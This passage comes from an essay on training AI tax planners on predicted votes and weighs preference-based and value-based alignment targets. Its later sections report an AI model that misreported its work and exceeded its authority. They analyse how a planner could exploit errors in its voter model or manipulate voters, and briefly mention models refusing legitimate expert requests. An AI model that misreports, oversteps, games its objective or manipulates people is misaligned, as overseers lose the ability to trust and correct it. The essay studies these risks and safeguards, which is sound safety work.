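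People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that groups who disagree can often use separate systems, and that designers can ask what people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. Separate systems don't help with a tax, which has to apply to everyone. Predicting a hypothetical negotiation requires a model of people, which can be wrong in the same ways as a model of voters, and the prediction can't be checked against a real negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people will agree on standards more easily than on a common scale for comparing everyone's welfare. This seems right for a standard like explaining decisions, but less so for how much tax the rich should pay.

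*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that people with bad values may negotiate a bad standard, and that the process would make this standard look justified. It proposes a floor that AI systems must never go below, but leaves wide room for disagreement above it. It accepts that this would rule out many things people want. Someone also has to set the floor, but constitutions show that a society can protect basic rights and still have a procedure for revising them.

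### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can serve as proxies for values, because people form their preferences partly from their values. They also accept single scores for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one consideration off against another, such as buying groceries. The common fund resembles these tasks because its outcomes are all in coins. Their criticism therefore applies much more strongly to a planner for a whole tax system than to HCRM.

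The best defence of using preferences is that nobody can observe values directly. A designer who believes that a rule respects people's values needs a way to find out if she is wrong, and asking people who have lived under the rule is one of the better ways. Even unstable votes can show her that she has badly misjudged what people care about.

Treating votes as evidence leads to different decisions from treating them as the target. Suppose a rule wins 60% of the votes, and interviewers then find that many of its supporters misunderstood it. Researchers who treat votes as evidence would explain the rule better and hold another vote. A system trained to win votes would not be rewarded for correcting the misunderstanding if doing so lost support.

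Developers already use preferences partly as evidence in RLHF. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being truthful or harmless, rather than which answer they personally like. Researchers could train a planner on similar judgements, such as which rule treated the poorest player more fairly. The 2022 survey asked players about fairness, but the training used only predicted votes.

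*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends relying less on observed behaviour and more on axioms that people accept in advance. For example, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, the system would infer that she prefers A to C without asking her. This saves questions and prevents inconsistent answers, but it also keeps researchers from seeing an inconsistency that might have been a sign she was unsure.

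### Idealised preferences and learned values

Another option is to aim for what people would want under better conditions. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, a powerful AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

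This would remove votes based on false beliefs, and perhaps some preferences formed under hardship. But Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher David Hume, notes that information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a cruel one. Yudkowsky's proposal would therefore depend heavily on people wishing to be kinder than they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it is far from clear how to put such ideas into practice. Real players could have proved the predictions about HCRM wrong, but this approach would be very hard to test because nobody can poll the wiser people whose wishes the system is supposed to follow.

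*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from people's actual choices. Each person compares pairs of behaviours, stating which they prefer overall and which better fits each value on a list. A computer uses the answers to learn a shared score for each value, sort people into groups with similar priorities, and estimate how much weight each group gives to each value.

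For example, suppose the values are equality and reward for effort, and the computer has learned the scores for three rules.

| | Equality | Reward for effort | Group 1 (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Group 2 (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Rule B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Rule C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

A vote between A and B would show only that the groups disagree. The weights suggest a reason for the disagreement, and they also suggest that both groups might accept rule C, even if nobody has voted on it.

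The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how important they think it is. This is doubtful for fairness. Some people think equality means equal pay for everyone, while others think it means equal pay for equal effort. If people are evenly split, then whenever the two meanings conflict, any shared score for equality will contradict half of them.

The computer also learns a separate decision rule for each group. That would suit personal assistants, but people who share a fund need a single rule, so the planner would still have to combine the groups' preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two artificial environments, so it is unclear how well it would work on a real public.

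### Why HCRM was an easy case

Choosing a good target is no use if the trained system does something else. With HCRM, people can check almost everything the system could do. The network receives 12 numbers and produces four shares of the fund. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the head player can contribute anything from 0 to 10 coins and each tail player from 0 to 4. Since the order of the tail players makes no difference, there are 385 combinations. The total for all five conditions in Experiment 2 is 4,235. A computer could print the result for each combination, and a person could read the list in a day.

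HCRM has no memory, so it can't behave well during testing and change its behaviour later in response to what has happened. It treats a test and a real game the same way if the numbers are the same. It can only divide the coins in the fund, and it gives no account of its actions that people would need to trust.

The experiment shows that training on predicted votes can produce a popular rule when people can fully inspect the result. It provides very little evidence about systems too complex to inspect fully.

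### When an agent goes beyond its authority

General-purpose agents are language models that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers. Nobody can list every situation they might face or every action they might take. The language models that set taxes in simulations are more limited, but a planner that collected its own data and drafted its own legislation would be a general-purpose agent.

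In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authority without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

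OpenAI had reported much better results for the previous version only weeks earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These are the company's own figures for one test, and it may have used different tests on GPT-6.1. Still, GPT-6.1 was not good enough to release, so good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

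No method of combining preferences would have fixed this problem. Almost everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't exceed its authority or misreport its work. If OpenAI had polled the whole world and everyone had voted against such behaviour, it would have trained towards the same target and ended up with the same model.

People could vote on how far an AI agent should go before asking permission, but OpenAI would still have to train a model to respect that limit. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in tests of GPT-6.1, which was less likely than earlier models to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI finds it hard to keep agents within their limits while letting them push through obstacles.

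Training on preferences could make the alignment problem worse. If raters see only an agent's summary of its work, they may prefer a false claim of success to an honest admission of failure. This may explain GPT-6.1's behaviour, but OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it shelved the model.

### Exploiting errors in the model of voters

A planner can do what it was trained to do and still produce a bad rule, because training maximises predicted votes instead of real ones. Gabriel warns that even when a system's objective is almost right, the outcome that scores highest could be disastrous by the standard people care about.

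Searching through more rules can make this problem worse. Suppose every available rule would actually win 50% of the votes, but the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The planner picks the rule with the highest predicted share.

| Rules compared | Average predicted share for the chosen rule | Real share |
|---|---|---|
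| 10 | 57.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 69.3% | 50% |

Errors can also be systematic, and training can exploit them. The 2022 voting formula, for example, ignored the coins that players kept. Suppose a tail player with 4 coins contributes all of them under rule X and gets 4.4 back. Under rule Y, she contributes 1 coin, keeps 3 and gets 1.6 back, so she ends the round with 4.6. After ten such rounds, the formula puts the probability that she votes for X above 99.9%, although Y leaves her better off.

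HCRM doesn't seem to have benefited much from errors in its simulated players. If it had, real players should have liked it less than the simulation predicted, but it won slightly more votes than predicted against the liberal egalitarian rule, and its results against the other two philosophical rules were near the top of the predicted range or slightly above it. Such errors hurt the rational mechanism more.

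### Changing what voters want

A planner could also win more votes by changing people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that tries to satisfy someone's current preferences may end up manipulating them. Preventing this would require distinguishing legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones, and they say it is not obvious how to do that.

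Suppose a planner could win 3 more votes in every 100 by improving a tax rule, or 5 more by writing a misleading message about the existing rule. If its only goal is to win votes, it will write the misleading message.

HCRM couldn't send messages. It also couldn't pay people badly in early rounds to make ordinary payments seem generous later, because it had no memory and treated every round alike. A planner with memory might learn to do this if researchers trained it on votes at the end of the game. A tax planner that operated for years would have many more opportunities to lower people's expectations.

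Planners based on language models could also talk to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

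In a follow-up, the experts used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments. The AI still did better. Its advantage seemed to come from presenting more information more quickly, because the coached experts could match the AI when it was limited to human writing speed and message length.

These experiments tested persuasion in conversation, not votes on an AI-designed rule. But they suggest that a planner that explains its own proposals could win votes through the explanation as well as the rule. This isn't necessarily manipulation, since more information can help people vote well. But a long series of true statements can still mislead people if every statement supports the same side.

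### How well the safeguards work

Supporters can answer that researchers test the rules on new people, limit what the planner can do, and leave adoption to humans. Testing on new people is the best protection against errors in the model of voters, because real people don't share them. But if researchers test 20 new rules that are no better than the old one, using the usual 5% threshold each time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to win. So they should choose a rule first, then test it once on people who had no part in choosing it.

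A new vote won't reveal undue influence if the planner can influence the new voters too. Researchers could show some people the planner's explanation and others a neutral, independently written one. If the rule wins 60% of the votes with the planner's explanation and 48% with the neutral one, the planner's explanation added 12 points of support. A second vote a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

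Limiting the planner's actions prevents some failures altogether. HCRM could only divide the fund, so it couldn't go beyond its authority. A tax planner could similarly be limited to producing a table of rates, with no access to outside tools or contact with voters. It would be safer but less useful, since it couldn't interview people or answer their questions.

Designers can also limit how hard the system optimises. Gabriel mentions "quantilizers", which treat a top tier of outcomes as equally good instead of always choosing the best. In the earlier example with 10,000 rules, choosing at random from the top tenth would reduce the average overestimate from about 19 points to 9. But when some rules really are better than others, the system will often miss the best one.

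Elected officials can reject a rule for reasons that the votes didn't capture, such as its effect on people outside the electorate. But a planner that explains its own proposals could persuade officials as well as voters. GPT-6.1's inaccurate reports show another problem, because people can't meaningfully approve an action that the system has misdescribed.

### New situations and more capable planners

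HCRM provides some evidence that a rule can work in conditions missing from the data on how people play. The virtual players had not learned from any games in which tail players had 6 or 8 coins, but real players in those conditions still gave HCRM a majority against all three philosophical rules. This was a modest test, because the game was the same and the data covered both smaller and larger endowments.

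A real tax would be a much bigger change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model of people's preferences in one context is unlikely to work in others. Gabriel notes that people's choices also provide little information about rare situations, such as emergencies. Votes from ordinary years may be a poor guide to what people would want from the tax system in a pandemic.

Good average results can hide failures in unusual cases. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 prompts in which goals conflicted, the people affected disagreed or important information was missing. Of 364 responses from four language models, 13.7% handled the problem properly, or 27.2% if partial successes count. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model might refuse to help an expert without asking whether they had permission to do the work. The prompts were artificial and deliberately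 difficult, so the figures don't show how often models fail in normal use. A tax planner could have a similar weakness if its rule won most votes but cut off support for a few families in unusual circumstances.

More capable planners will probably predict votes more accurately. This should make the approach safer when the planner can only set payouts, because there would be fewer errors to exploit. If the planner also talks to voters, the same ability could help it find messages that will change their minds.
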